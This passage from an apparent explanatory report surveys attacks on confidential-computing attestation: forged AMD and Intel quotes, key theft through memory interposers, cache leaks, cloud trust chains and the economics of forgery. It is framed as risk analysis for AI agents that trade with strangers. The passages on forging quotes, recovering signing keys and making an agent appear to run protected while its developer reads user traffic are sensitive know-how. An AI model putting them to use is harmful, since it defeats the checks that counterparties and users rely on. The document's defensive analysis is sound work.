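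Anyone with the root seed can forge quotes for every firmware version, including future ones, so requiring a recent version does not protect A. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on newer firmware. But Shen and Qin point out that an operator can reinstall the old firmware, because Milan does not prevent this and the vulnerable loading code is permanently built into the chip. When they reported the theft of the seed, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on the earlier one.

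That reply does not help A, who cannot tell which Milan chips have already lost their seeds. The safest policy is to refuse quotes from Milan chips whenever much is at stake. On the two later generations, AMD also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware, which prevents the first step of the attack.

### Genuine chips that sign false measurements

AMD's security processor stores each virtual machine's measurement in the server's main memory, along with settings such as whether debugging is allowed. The Reverse Map Table, which records who may use each page of memory, keeps the hypervisor from altering this data. The security processor fills in the table when the server starts and reaches main memory through the chip's internal network, called Infinity Fabric. An attacker who corrupts the table or the network's traffic can replace a measurement, and the chip will sign the false one with its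 genuine key.

In 2025, Schlüter and Shinde's *RMPocalypse* exploited a brief gap in the table's protection during start-up. Overwriting eight bytes was enough to compromise the whole table and forge attestation. A series of attacks on the internal network followed, mostly from the same group at ETH Zurich. The researchers call them interconnect corruption attacks, or XCA.

The BIOS sets some of the network's routing rules. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that rules for devices take priority over rules for memory. A malicious BIOS can therefore divert the security processor's writes away from the table. This leaves the table unprotected, so the hypervisor can change a virtual machine's record. The team used this to forge quotes and to turn on debugging while a protected virtual machine was running.

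*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires control of only the hypervisor. A hypervisor can have the security processor do routine jobs, such as moving a page of memory. The attack makes these jobs write to the controls of the chip's internal devices instead of to memory. The hypervisor is not allowed to make such writes itself, but the security processor can because it has the highest privileges on the chip. The researchers used these writes to switch off a safeguard that keeps other devices out of protected memory, and could then forge quotes and enable debugging. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and always worked.

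XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack of the same name, which exploits the fact that the main processor cores keep recent data in their caches. The hypervisor can change a setting to make the security processor ignore those caches. The security processor then reads outdated data from memory, and the caches can later overwrite what it writes. The hypervisor can use this to alter the record that holds a virtual machine's measurement and settings. In the demonstration, it turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

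Mior, an attack made public in November 2026, sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026). The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers used a graphics card because it could return the values the security processor expected. They believe the processor reads values back to check them. Start-up finished without errors even though part of the real table was still empty. The researchers then read and wrote a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

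In another test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's quotes contained the harmless machine's measurement. B's operator could use the same method to run a program that keeps A's sample while presenting the measurement of the published program, which erases it. A would still find the right measurement, a fresh random number and a valid chain of certificates.

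The researchers describe Mior as software-only because the attacker does not tamper with the chip or its memory, although the server must contain a suitable device. Fabricked and BreakFAST also forge quotes this way. Mior is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked, and AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop it.

The table below also includes Skyfall, which steals secrets without forging quotes. Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD's processor design, and Milan belongs to Zen 3.

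| Attack | Access needed | Server chips | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Some Zen 5 chips, though AMD also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | SEV firmware in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
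| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Shown on EPYC processors | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD accepted Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus as genuine vulnerabilities. It scored the severity of Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10 and Staleus at 4.0, while one of BreakFAST's two flaws scored 8.5, according to the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-61972* (2026). In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD justifies the low score for Staleus partly by saying that the attack requires precise timing, but the researchers report that it succeeds every time. Even if AMD is right, an operator with their own server can keep trying.

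### Secrets that leak behind a true quote

An AMD processor finds data in its cache quickly by guessing the location from a short hash of the address. If two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly use data that belongs to the wrong one. *SKYFALL* explains that this also happens with memory that software cannot normally access. A hypervisor can make a virtual machine's startup fail after the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and then read what is left there.

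The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A's check would detect this, because a modified kernel changes the measurement. But The Hacker News reports that a real attacker could leave the kernel unmodified and run the virtual machine in small steps until the key appeared.

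An operator who captured the key bound to B's quote in this way could read A's sample and impersonate the attested program. An operator who secretly turns on debugging can do the same, even though the quote A received showed debugging as off.

### Whether software can forge a TDX quote

None of these attacks forged an Intel TDX quote by software alone, but such an attack may still be possible. XCA explains that Staleus does not apply to TDX because TDX does not depend on a separate security processor. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how Intel checks its chips' internal network, but gave up because the mechanism is secret and undocumented. Intel's design may resist software attacks better, or outsiders may have had less chance to find its flaws.

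De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged TDX quotes in *DDRop*, but they needed an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Software attacks may also be a concern, because an SGX quoting enclave signs TDX quotes, and Foreshadow and SGAxe both extracted keys from a quoting enclave on earlier Intel chips.

### Patches and minimum versions

Chip makers reply that they can patch software flaws, and that the checking party can demand the patch. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest version number that a quote should contain, which is 28 for the EPYC 9004 series and 5 for the 9005 series. An operator who reinstalls older firmware also goes back to an older key, so they can't produce a quote with the higher number. Fabricked corrupts measurements without revealing the root seed, so once A enforces the minimum, it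 can rely on new quotes not being forged through this flaw.

But A first has to know the minimum. Researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, AMD released the server fixes in November and December, and the bulletin with the version numbers appeared on 14 April 2026. AMD's Staleus bulletin names the firmware packages with the fix but gives no minimum for quotes. On Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers, the same packages fix Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, so the minimum for Fabricked probably covers all three. If A's code contains the minimum, raising it also changes A's measurement, which affects A's partners as any other update would.

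Even after a patch, a stolen key for the old firmware still works against anyone who accepts that version, unless the chip maker revokes the key's certificate. But with SGX's older signature scheme, each revoked chip made every later check slower. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that an attacker with $36 million could steal and publish about 720,000 keys, enough to make attestation take an hour for an entire group of machines.

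A stolen key also makes old records less reliable. Suppose B saved a quote as evidence that it ran the deletion program last year. If someone has since stolen the key for that firmware version, they could have forged the same quote yesterday. B would need independent proof of the date, such as a hash of the quote recorded on a blockchain before the theft.

One check at the start is not enough for a commitment that lasts months, because someone may discover a flaw before B has done its part. A could require a new quote before each stage and reserve the right to withdraw if B's operator doesn't install a fix. This protects later stages, but not a dataset that A has already sent.

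A strict minimum firmware version also excludes honest agents whose hosts are slow to update. For a small sale, A may accept the risk of older firmware. If A could lose far more than it stands to gain, even the latest version may not be safe enough. Servers with the fix for Fabricked met AMD's published minimum and were still vulnerable to Mior.

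## Forged quotes from physical access

Researchers have forged quotes for both Intel's and AMD's TEEs by tampering with the hardware, sometimes with parts that cost less than $200. Cloud customers seldom have to worry about this, because data centres keep strangers out. Agent A has more reason to worry, because B's owner may also own the machine that B runs on and could open it at any time.

Most of these attacks target the server's memory. A TEE keeps data unencrypted only inside the processor, which encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns. The modules plug into slots on the motherboard, where B's owner can record or alter everything that passes between them and the processor, but the owner sees only ciphertext (encrypted data). Two weaknesses in the encryption make this access useful.

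### What server memory encryption leaves out

Server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so as long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If a program writes "yes" to an address, then "no", then "yes" again, an observer sees the first ciphertext return and learns that the value has changed back. Anyone who can work out which ciphertext stands for which value can read that address from then on without the encryption key.

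Probabilistic encryption prevents this by mixing in a value that changes with every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that SGX on Intel's consumer processors used this kind of encryption, but it protected only a small amount of memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

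Server TEEs also lack freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. Old ciphertext still decrypts normally, so decryption doesn't reveal that a value is out of date. Suppose a program with a $100 budget spends $60 and records that $40 remain. If its owner can make the memory keep the old ciphertext, the program will read its remaining budget as $100.

### A voltage glitch and a false memory size

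In 2021, *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, by Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and Seifert, described an early attack that targeted the security processor in AMD chips rather than the memory. The researchers disturbed the chip's supply voltage while this processor was starting, which caused an error in its permanent start-up code and let them run their own firmware. They could then extract the secrets behind the chip's attestation keys and derive valid keys for any firmware version. The attack worked on the first three generations of AMD's Zen server chips. The attacker did not need physical access to the victim's server, because a key from any genuine chip of the right kind could sign false quotes. Shen and Qin later obtained the same kind of secret from Milan chips using only software.

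BadRAM, from 2024, exploited the small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. With about $10 of equipment, the researchers made a module report twice its real size, so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. The hypervisor could use the second address to access data that the TEE protected under the first. On SEV-SNP, this was enough to forge attestation. KU Leuven, the university where several of the researchers work, says that Intel and AMD have since released software fixes that check for duplicate addresses when the server starts.

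### Boards between the processor and the memory

The later attacks use an interposer to observe or alter the traffic between the processor and its memory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used one to learn which addresses an SGX program was accessing. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Recent attacks are far cheaper:

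| Attack | Memory type | Cost of parts | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Brief access | Redirects addresses |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes to extract a key | Records traffic |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Records traffic |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Minutes to install | Discards writes |

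Servers with Intel TDX use DDR5, the newer type of memory. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press account that gives only three minutes for TEE.fail. The price of DDRop's parts assumes a batch of ten and excludes labour and development. All four attacks also require control of the server's software, which an owner already has.

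Battering RAM gets around the fixes for BadRAM. Its board behaves normally while the server starts and checks for duplicate addresses. Afterwards, a switch makes the board redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls, according to a statement by the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP, and on Intel's servers it can expose the attestation key.

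### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a signing key

WireTap and TEE.fail come from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue. Both record memory traffic while a TEE signs something, and both exploit a weakness in a common type of signature. For each signature, the program picks a secret number k, which it must never use again. It then publishes a number r, computed from k, together with

s = (h + r × key) / k

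where h is the hash of the message. Anyone who has the message and its signature knows h, r and s. Someone who also learns k can work out the key:

key = (s × k − h) / r.

If the key is 7, k is 3, r is 2 and h is 1, then s is (1 + 14)/3 = 5. Working backwards, (5 × 3 − 1)/2 gives 7 again. (Real signatures again use remainders.)

The TEE never reveals k, but it uses k in many small steps to calculate r. To save time, the program first fills a table with precomputed values. It then goes through k a few bits at a time and looks up the entry for those bits. At four bits per lookup, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k requires 64 lookups.

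The values in the table are not secret, so the attacker can build a dictionary that pairs each one with its ciphertext. When the program looks up a value, the attacker finds its ciphertext in the dictionary and learns four more bits of k. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover an Intel key from a single signing operation.

The attackers stole the key that the second Intel enclave in the chain uses to certify the quoting enclave's keys, not the quoting enclave's own key. With the stolen key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer. The server they attacked was fully updated, and Intel's verification service gave it the highest status, "UpToDate".

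As Sakurai explains, SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. AMD SEV-SNP's attestation key belongs to the security processor, and TEE.fail did not extract it. Chuang and colleagues instead took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 chip. Zen 5 can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a board on the memory bus can still read it.

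A's sample is at risk in either case, because an owner who recovers the private key that B's program created for the sale can read the sample without forging a quote.

### How DDRop changes a measurement

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack on DDR5 that alters memory traffic instead of only recording it. Its board drops selected writes without triggering an error, so the processor reads the old data as if it were new. The board works at full memory speed, so it is harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers, which had to slow the memory down.

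On TDX, the attack starts with the attacker's own virtual machine. For each virtual machine, Intel's firmware keeps a page table that translates the machine's addresses into physical memory addresses. The table is stored encrypted in the memory modules, and the hypervisor is not allowed to change it. When the firmware adds a page to the table, it first fills that page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page still holds ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier, which decrypts into entries of the attacker's choice.

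The rogue machine can now reach any address in the server's memory, including the record that holds its own measurement. It replaces the measurement with a trusted program's. When it next requests attestation, Intel's firmware returns the false value as genuine. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the step that gives access to the page table works every time.

TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks, but these only stop one virtual machine from tampering with data encrypted under another machine's key. The rogue machine's record is encrypted under its own key, so the forgery still works.

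In TDX's default mode, DDRop can also turn on debugging in a victim's virtual machine. Debugging depends on a single bit. The attacker cannot choose its value, because data encrypted under the wrong key decrypts into noise, but the noise sets the bit correctly half the time. Once debugging is on, the attacker can copy the victim's memory and then restore the original record, so the victim's attestation looks the same as before.

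B's owner could use either method to keep A's sample, just as with the software attacks on AMD's chips.

### What the researchers forged

The TEE.fail team made a TDX quote with meaningless measurements to show what a stolen Intel key could do. The quote passed the standard checks at "UpToDate" status, and also passed on a test blockchain that used contracts from Automata, a company whose software checks quotes for many blockchain projects. A would reject this quote after comparing its measurements with reference values, but the team could have signed the expected measurements just as easily with the same key.

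Researchers used the WireTap attack to forge an SGX quote, which let them join Secret Network's test network and receive the seed that protects its contracts' data. Secret Network had already excluded machines with the Intel processor flaw that van Schaik and colleagues had used to extract such a seed, but WireTap does not need that flaw. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team also used a stolen key to fake proofs of storage on Crust, a network that pays people to store files.

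In a later demonstration, Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to take a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave. With that key, they obtained the network's master key without forging a quote, so protecting the attestation keys would not have been enough to secure the network.

They also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs without breaking a GPU. Such hardware requires two quotes. They forged the TDX quote for the virtual machine and presented a genuine GPU quote from a different computer as their own. Both quotes passed, although the work ran without TEE protection. One of the programs they tested was a chat interface for a language model. A developer could use the same method to make an agent appear to run on protected hardware while the developer reads everything its users send it.

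Some of these demonstrations are weak evidence about systems already in use. TEE.fail attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, but Flashbots replied that the attack ran on a test instance in a laboratory and that the real system does not allow such physical access. Physical access matters for agents too, since many of them would run on machines that only their owners control.

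Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns which key was stolen. The TEE.fail team set up a bot that used a genuine key to forge quotes on request. Intel then updated its revocation lists so that the bot's quotes would fail, and asked everyone who checks quotes to download lists issued after 9 November 2025. A checking tool that came with the bot still accepted the quotes because it used an old copy of the list.

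If an owner keeps a stolen key private, Intel gets no such warning. Every Intel server has its own key, so one theft compromises only one machine's identity. But as Keysight (2025) points out, whoever checks a quote cannot tell whether a stolen key signed it. The owner can therefore use that one key to mislead everyone who accepts quotes from that server.

### Why Intel and AMD call this out of scope

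Neither Intel nor AMD treats the 2025 interposer attacks as flaws to fix. Intel (2025) answered the reports on WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper that had already described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel writes that this encryption provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks.

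Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. The companies can fairly reply that they documented the limits before these attacks appeared. But many projects chose TEEs so that they would not have to trust whoever runs the machine. Chuang and colleagues see this mismatch as the main problem: chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator.

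The companies' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. If B runs there on a rented server, B's owner cannot install a board without help from the staff. Several people would probably have to know, and the provider could lose far more business than the owner gains from cheating A.

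This protection is incomplete because, as De Meulemeester and colleagues note, DDRop needs only one short visit, after which the attacker can do everything in software. They say an attacker could get a board into a server through a rogue technician, tampering with parts during delivery, or access compelled by a government. The effort makes little sense for a small dataset but could be worthwhile for a secret that interests a state. However, the essay argues that a government would more likely go through the provider's lawyers than send somebody with an interposer.

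When B's owner also owns the server, the only obstacles to these attacks are their cost and difficulty. The owner can work for as long as necessary without being stopped or seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cheating a cooperator brings B's owner 2 more units than honest trade. If each unit is worth $10, the owner gains an extra $20 per deal, so the parts for DDRop pay for themselves after eight deals. A $1,000 set-up would take 50 deals to pay off. The owner would also need a suitable server and considerable skill, though less skill now that De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs and code.

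A cannot tell these two cases apart from an ordinary quote. Flashbots writes that attestation looks the same from a data centre as from a garage. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to the Flashbots essay, anyone can run it at home on a TDX server and get a quote that looks like one from Google's cloud. A should assume that B's owner can open the server unless it has separate proof of the server's location, which the next section discusses.

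The essay found that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already limited who could run a machine or began to do so. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid quote. This is a problem for agents that hope to rely on attestation alone when dealing with strangers.

Using several machines with different owners makes false results easier to catch but leaks more likely. Suppose each owner independently has a 5 per cent chance of cheating. If five machines do the same calculation, one honest machine is enough to expose a false result, and the chance that all five cheat is about 3 in 10 million. But if all five hold A's sample, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 23 per cent. To protect a secret, A would have to split it so that no machine holds all of it, which makes the computation slower and more expensive.

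### The price of stronger memory protection

To make memory encryption both probabilistic and fresh, the processor would have to keep track of every write. One way is to store a counter for each block of memory, increase it whenever the block changes, and mix it into the encryption. With an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, 1 TB of memory would need another 128 GB for counters. An attacker could replay old counters along with old data, so the processor would have to protect the counters as well. The usual method is to combine them in a tree of hashes and keep the top value inside the chip, but this adds work to memory accesses.

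The older SGX had this kind of overhead even though it protected only a small amount of memory. Sakurai writes that Intel has discontinued it on consumer processors partly because of its performance, and that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Existing servers will stay vulnerable even if one arrives, because a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues.

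Easier measures help only against some of the attacks. Intel recommends the stronger integrity mode on recent Xeon processors to guard against duplicate addresses like those Battering RAM creates, but DDRop can forge a measurement even in that mode. Programs can also add a changing counter to sensitive data before the processor encrypts it, so the ciphertext doesn't repeat. One version, described in a press report that a reader quotes under Schneier's article, adds 64 bits of counter to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the data's size, which is practical for a few keys but not for a large AI model. The counter also does nothing to guarantee freshness.

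SecurityWeek lists faster memory as one possible defence against WireTap, because WireTap's board has to slow memory traffic down to record it. DDRop's board already runs at the full speed of DDR5, so speed alone would not stop it.

Neither Intel nor AMD announced a new memory encryption engine in its notices on these attacks. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection against physical attacks into the back of the silicon. The announcement appears to concern Versal Gen 2, a line of reprogrammable chips, not the EPYC processors that run SEV-SNP. Even on an EPYC processor, protecting the back of the chip would not stop someone from recording the traffic between the processor and its memory.

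## Whose word a quote rests on

Even if nobody has tampered with B's server, A has to trust several companies to believe the quote. The chip maker certifies the key that signs the quote and writes the firmware that takes the measurement. If B rents its server, the cloud provider supplies the software that starts B's virtual machine, and its guards keep out people with interposers. If A has an online service check the quote, it also has to trust whoever runs that service.

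Any of these parties could mislead A by choice, under a government order, or because someone has broken into its systems. There is good evidence of what they are able to do, but little that they have done it:

| Party | How it could mislead A | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a key that belongs to no chip, or sign dishonest firmware | AMD keeps the seeds behind some attestation keys | Intel and AMD keep the secrets of every chip, and a government could get them |
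| Cloud provider | Put a backdoor in the boot software | Outsiders cannot rebuild most of this software | A provider has done this, or would under orders |
| Verification service | Approve a false quote | The large clouds' services apply reference values that outsiders cannot recompute | A service has approved a false quote on purpose |
| Data centre staff | Install an interposer | The attacks work in laboratories | Staff have carried one out |

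### Chip makers and legal orders

The chip maker has the most power, because A accepts any key it certifies. Intel or AMD could create a key outside any chip, certify it as genuine and use it to sign any measurement, and A would not detect the forgery.

AMD already holds some secrets that could be used to forge quotes. *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt et al., 2025) explains that an SEV-SNP chip can sign with a key from its own fuses or with one derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each cloud provider. The shared seed lets a provider move virtual machines between servers. Amazon's SEV-SNP machines use seed-derived keys, so someone who stole the seed from AMD's key service could forge their quotes without touching a chip.

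*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual employee's essay, suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they sell, though it admits that this is speculative. A government with those secrets and the cloud provider's help could read data inside a TEE. The essay points to national security letters, which are US government demands for records that can forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. But these letters cover records such as subscriber and billing details, so a demand for signing keys would need another legal power. The CLOUD Act, which Eisoldt and colleagues cite, lets American authorities compel providers to disclose stored data, even from servers abroad.

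Dionna Glaze, who led much of Google's work on firmware transparency until 2025, doubts that customers can ever stop having to trust their host. The essay quotes Glaze as saying that confidential computing makes compelled disclosure "technically too expensive", and that one whistleblower could destroy a provider that stole from its customers. This is a good reason to think that Google will not steal from A, but a weaker one if Google is obeying a secret order.

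### Google Cloud, Azure and AWS compared

When a virtual machine starts, firmware loads the kernel, which then loads the operating system and its programs. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg (2024), in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, rank attestation by how far up this chain the evidence reaches. A needs evidence that reaches the top, where B's trading program runs. In the Linux set-up described earlier, the chip's measurement covered the kernel because the firmware contained the kernel's hash. The big cloud providers do not let customers supply their own firmware, so the chip measures the provider's firmware, and the provider's software records most of what loads after it.

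| | Who signs | What the evidence covers | Can an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, TDX | Intel's chain of keys | Google's firmware, which then records the kernel and later software | Not the firmware; A can only compare it with a value that Google signs |
| Azure, SEV-SNP | AMD's chip, then Microsoft's software | Microsoft's start-up layer, which then records the operating system | Not the start-up layer |
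| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | The customer's enclave image | Yes for the image, but not for the AWS system that measures it |

Google's documents support the first row. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the chip's report as covering only the hardware and firmware environment. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a tool that downloads a signed reference value for the firmware and compares it with the quote. A match shows that Google approved the firmware, but A cannot recompute the value because Google has not published the source code. According to the essay, Google also leaves some boot tables unsigned (see the section on changes after measurement).

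On Azure, a layer of Microsoft software sits between the virtual machine and the chip. Eisoldt and colleagues found that this layer requests AMD's report once, at start-up, and stores it. B therefore cannot put A's random number into the chip's report, so Microsoft's software has to sign the number with its own key, which the stored report identifies. Microsoft has since published source code for the layer, but the essay found no way to confirm that a running copy matches it.

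Nitro Enclaves are simpler. AWS signs one document, and B's developer can make the enclave image reproducible, as Imamura did with Nix. But Amazon's hypervisor isolates the enclave without encrypting its memory, so Nitro offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro out of their review because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider.

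Of the machines in the review, only Amazon's SEV-SNP ones had firmware that outsiders could rebuild. But the measurement covers nothing beyond that firmware, and a closed-source Amazon tool modifies the operating system before launch. All five services in the review still require users to trust the provider. The essay by Ritual's employee reaches the same conclusion about all three companies. Ritual relies on TEEs, so the employee has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

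Nitro gives A the clearest evidence of which program B is running, as long as A is willing to rely on Amazon for everything else.

### Services that check quotes

MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, sorts ways of checking a quote by who does the checking. As the customer, A can check the signatures itself, use the cloud provider's service, or use the hardware maker's service. For GPUs in managed clouds, MITRE lists only the maker's service as available.

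Using a hosted attestation service saves A work, but the service then makes decisions for A. Google Cloud says its service keeps its own reference values and policies. Microsoft's service runs in an SGX enclave, but its code is closed, so customers can compare the enclave's measurement only with a value from Microsoft.

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that customers of Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers in TEEs, could have Intel's Trust Authority check their evidence. It calls Trust Authority an independent verifier, which is true with respect to Google, but on a TDX machine Intel is checking its own chips. Using it there doesn't require A to trust another company, but it also doesn't protect A if Intel is dishonest.

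### Evidence of who has the machine

An ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP quote does not show whether the server is in a guarded building. Nitro and Azure evidence, however, carries the provider's signature, which a server in a garage could not produce. According to the essay, Google had nothing comparable for TDX but was working on it.

Google's guide now describes such a check. A tool reads the processor's identifier from the certificate in the quote and looks it up in a public registry of Google's servers. The entry gives the server's zone and the date Google last provisioned its certificates. Google also places a hash of the virtual machine's project, zone and instance number in the quote, so B cannot pass off another customer's machine as its own. The lookup would fail if B's owner used a key stolen from a server at home, but it would still succeed with a key stolen from one of Google's servers.

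Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company vouch for its machines. Each server has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. The company, or someone acting for it, signs a statement that the server with this identifier belongs to a named owner, and A checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) leaves it to A to decide whose signatures to accept, which matters because B's owner could sign a statement falsely naming Google as the owner of a server in a garage.

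The endorsements last five years by default and cannot be revoked individually. The operator can reset a server to give it a new identifier, but a thief who kept the old key, certificate and endorsement could still present all three unless Intel had revoked the certificate. A would be safer accepting only recent endorsements. Intel has released tools to create and check them, which were not yet available when the essay was written, but the specification is still a draft. The essay reports no known equivalent for AMD.

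Data center execution assurance (DCEA) adds evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider certifies. The TPM and the TDX machine both record hashes of the same start-up process, so A can check that the records match. The TDX quote also contains a hash of the TPM's key, which makes it harder to combine evidence from two computers. If B's owner controls the whole server, DCEA uses another Intel feature to measure the hypervisor, so A can detect a modified hypervisor.

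Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), who both worked on DCEA, compare the two designs in *Mind the Gap*. They concede that Intel's simpler scheme may be enough when one company runs the hardware and the hypervisor, but consider DCEA more useful when strangers run them. Under either design, a dishonest data centre could move an endorsed server out of the building, and the server's evidence would stay valid until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory records.

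The Proof of Cloud alliance instead relies on people to inspect machines. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* says that several members must approve a machine before its identifier enters a public registry. zkVerify (2025) joined in December 2025. When the essay appeared, only this inspection was operating, and the registry could not yet be searched. The alliance also planned to use DCEA and continuous monitoring. Inspecting every processor by hand will be hard in a large cloud.

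### Why more vendors protect results better than secrets

Apple already combines several trust roots. Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone, began expanding to Google's data centres in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. The hardware includes Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices accept, so users have to trust Apple as well.

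Requiring two vendors has the same mixed effect as using several machine owners. A forger would need flaws in both vendors' attestation, but if both vendors' chips handle A's data, a flaw in either could leak it.

Splitting a secret among operators restores the advantage. If five operators hold shares, any three can rebuild the secret, and each has a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of a leak is about 0.12 per cent. If each held the whole secret, it would be 23 per cent. Both figures assume that the operators cheat independently. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes all five shares raises the chance of a leak from the split secret to about 1.1 per cent, and a government with authority over three of the operators could order them to hand over their shares.

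### When forgery pays

The break-even sums in the previous section follow a general rule. If C is the fixed cost of being able to forge quotes and g is the extra gain from each counterpart deceived, the attack breaks even after n deals, where

n = C / g.

A forger who spends $1,000 on an attack and gains $100 per deal breaks even after ten deals. A can keep its own deal small, but it can't control how many other agents the forger deceives. If a custody check forced the forger to also bribe a technician with $50,000, breaking even would take 510 deals.

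The forger's expected profit also depends on the risk of exposure. If each deal has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the forger, the forger can expect 20 deals and $2,000 before getting caught. Subtracting the $1,000 cost leaves $1,000, so a deposit larger than that, forfeited on exposure, would remove the expected profit. A deposit works against a payment that never arrives, because A will notice, but it works poorly against secret copying of a dataset.

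Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEEBFT*, apply similar reasoning to cloud companies. They assume that physical access is enough to break any TEE, and ask when companies would profit from doing so together. K companies must collude to attack a system worth V, and can extract a fraction β of its value before someone stops them. They are caught with probability p, and each then loses F. Each company's expected share of the prize is (1 − p)βV/K, and its expected penalty is pF. Collusion does not pay as long as

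V ≤ (K / β) × (p / (1 − p)) × F.

With K = 3, β = 6 per cent, p = 15 per cent and F = $135 billion, the limit is $1.19 trillion. It falls quickly under other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Value protected |
|---|---|
| Shamis and colleagues' baseline | $1.19 trillion |
| Penalty for the third-largest of five companies | $397 billion |
| The same, with one month's chance of detection | $31 billion |
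| Employees collude, each risking $10 million | $88 million |
| The same employees can take the full value at once | $5.3 million |

The $135 billion is 7.5 per cent of the market value of one of the largest technology companies. But Shamis and colleagues prove that colluders would choose the three companies with the least to lose, so only the third-largest of the five penalties matters. In their model of company sizes, that penalty is a third of the largest.

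The 15 per cent comes from estimates of how often authorities catch price-fixing cartels in a year, while β is close to one month's turnover on the stock market. The same detection rate is about 1.3 per cent per month. This correction may be too harsh, because a penalty can come after the attack ends, and Shamis and colleagues argue that physical tampering leaves more traces than price fixing.

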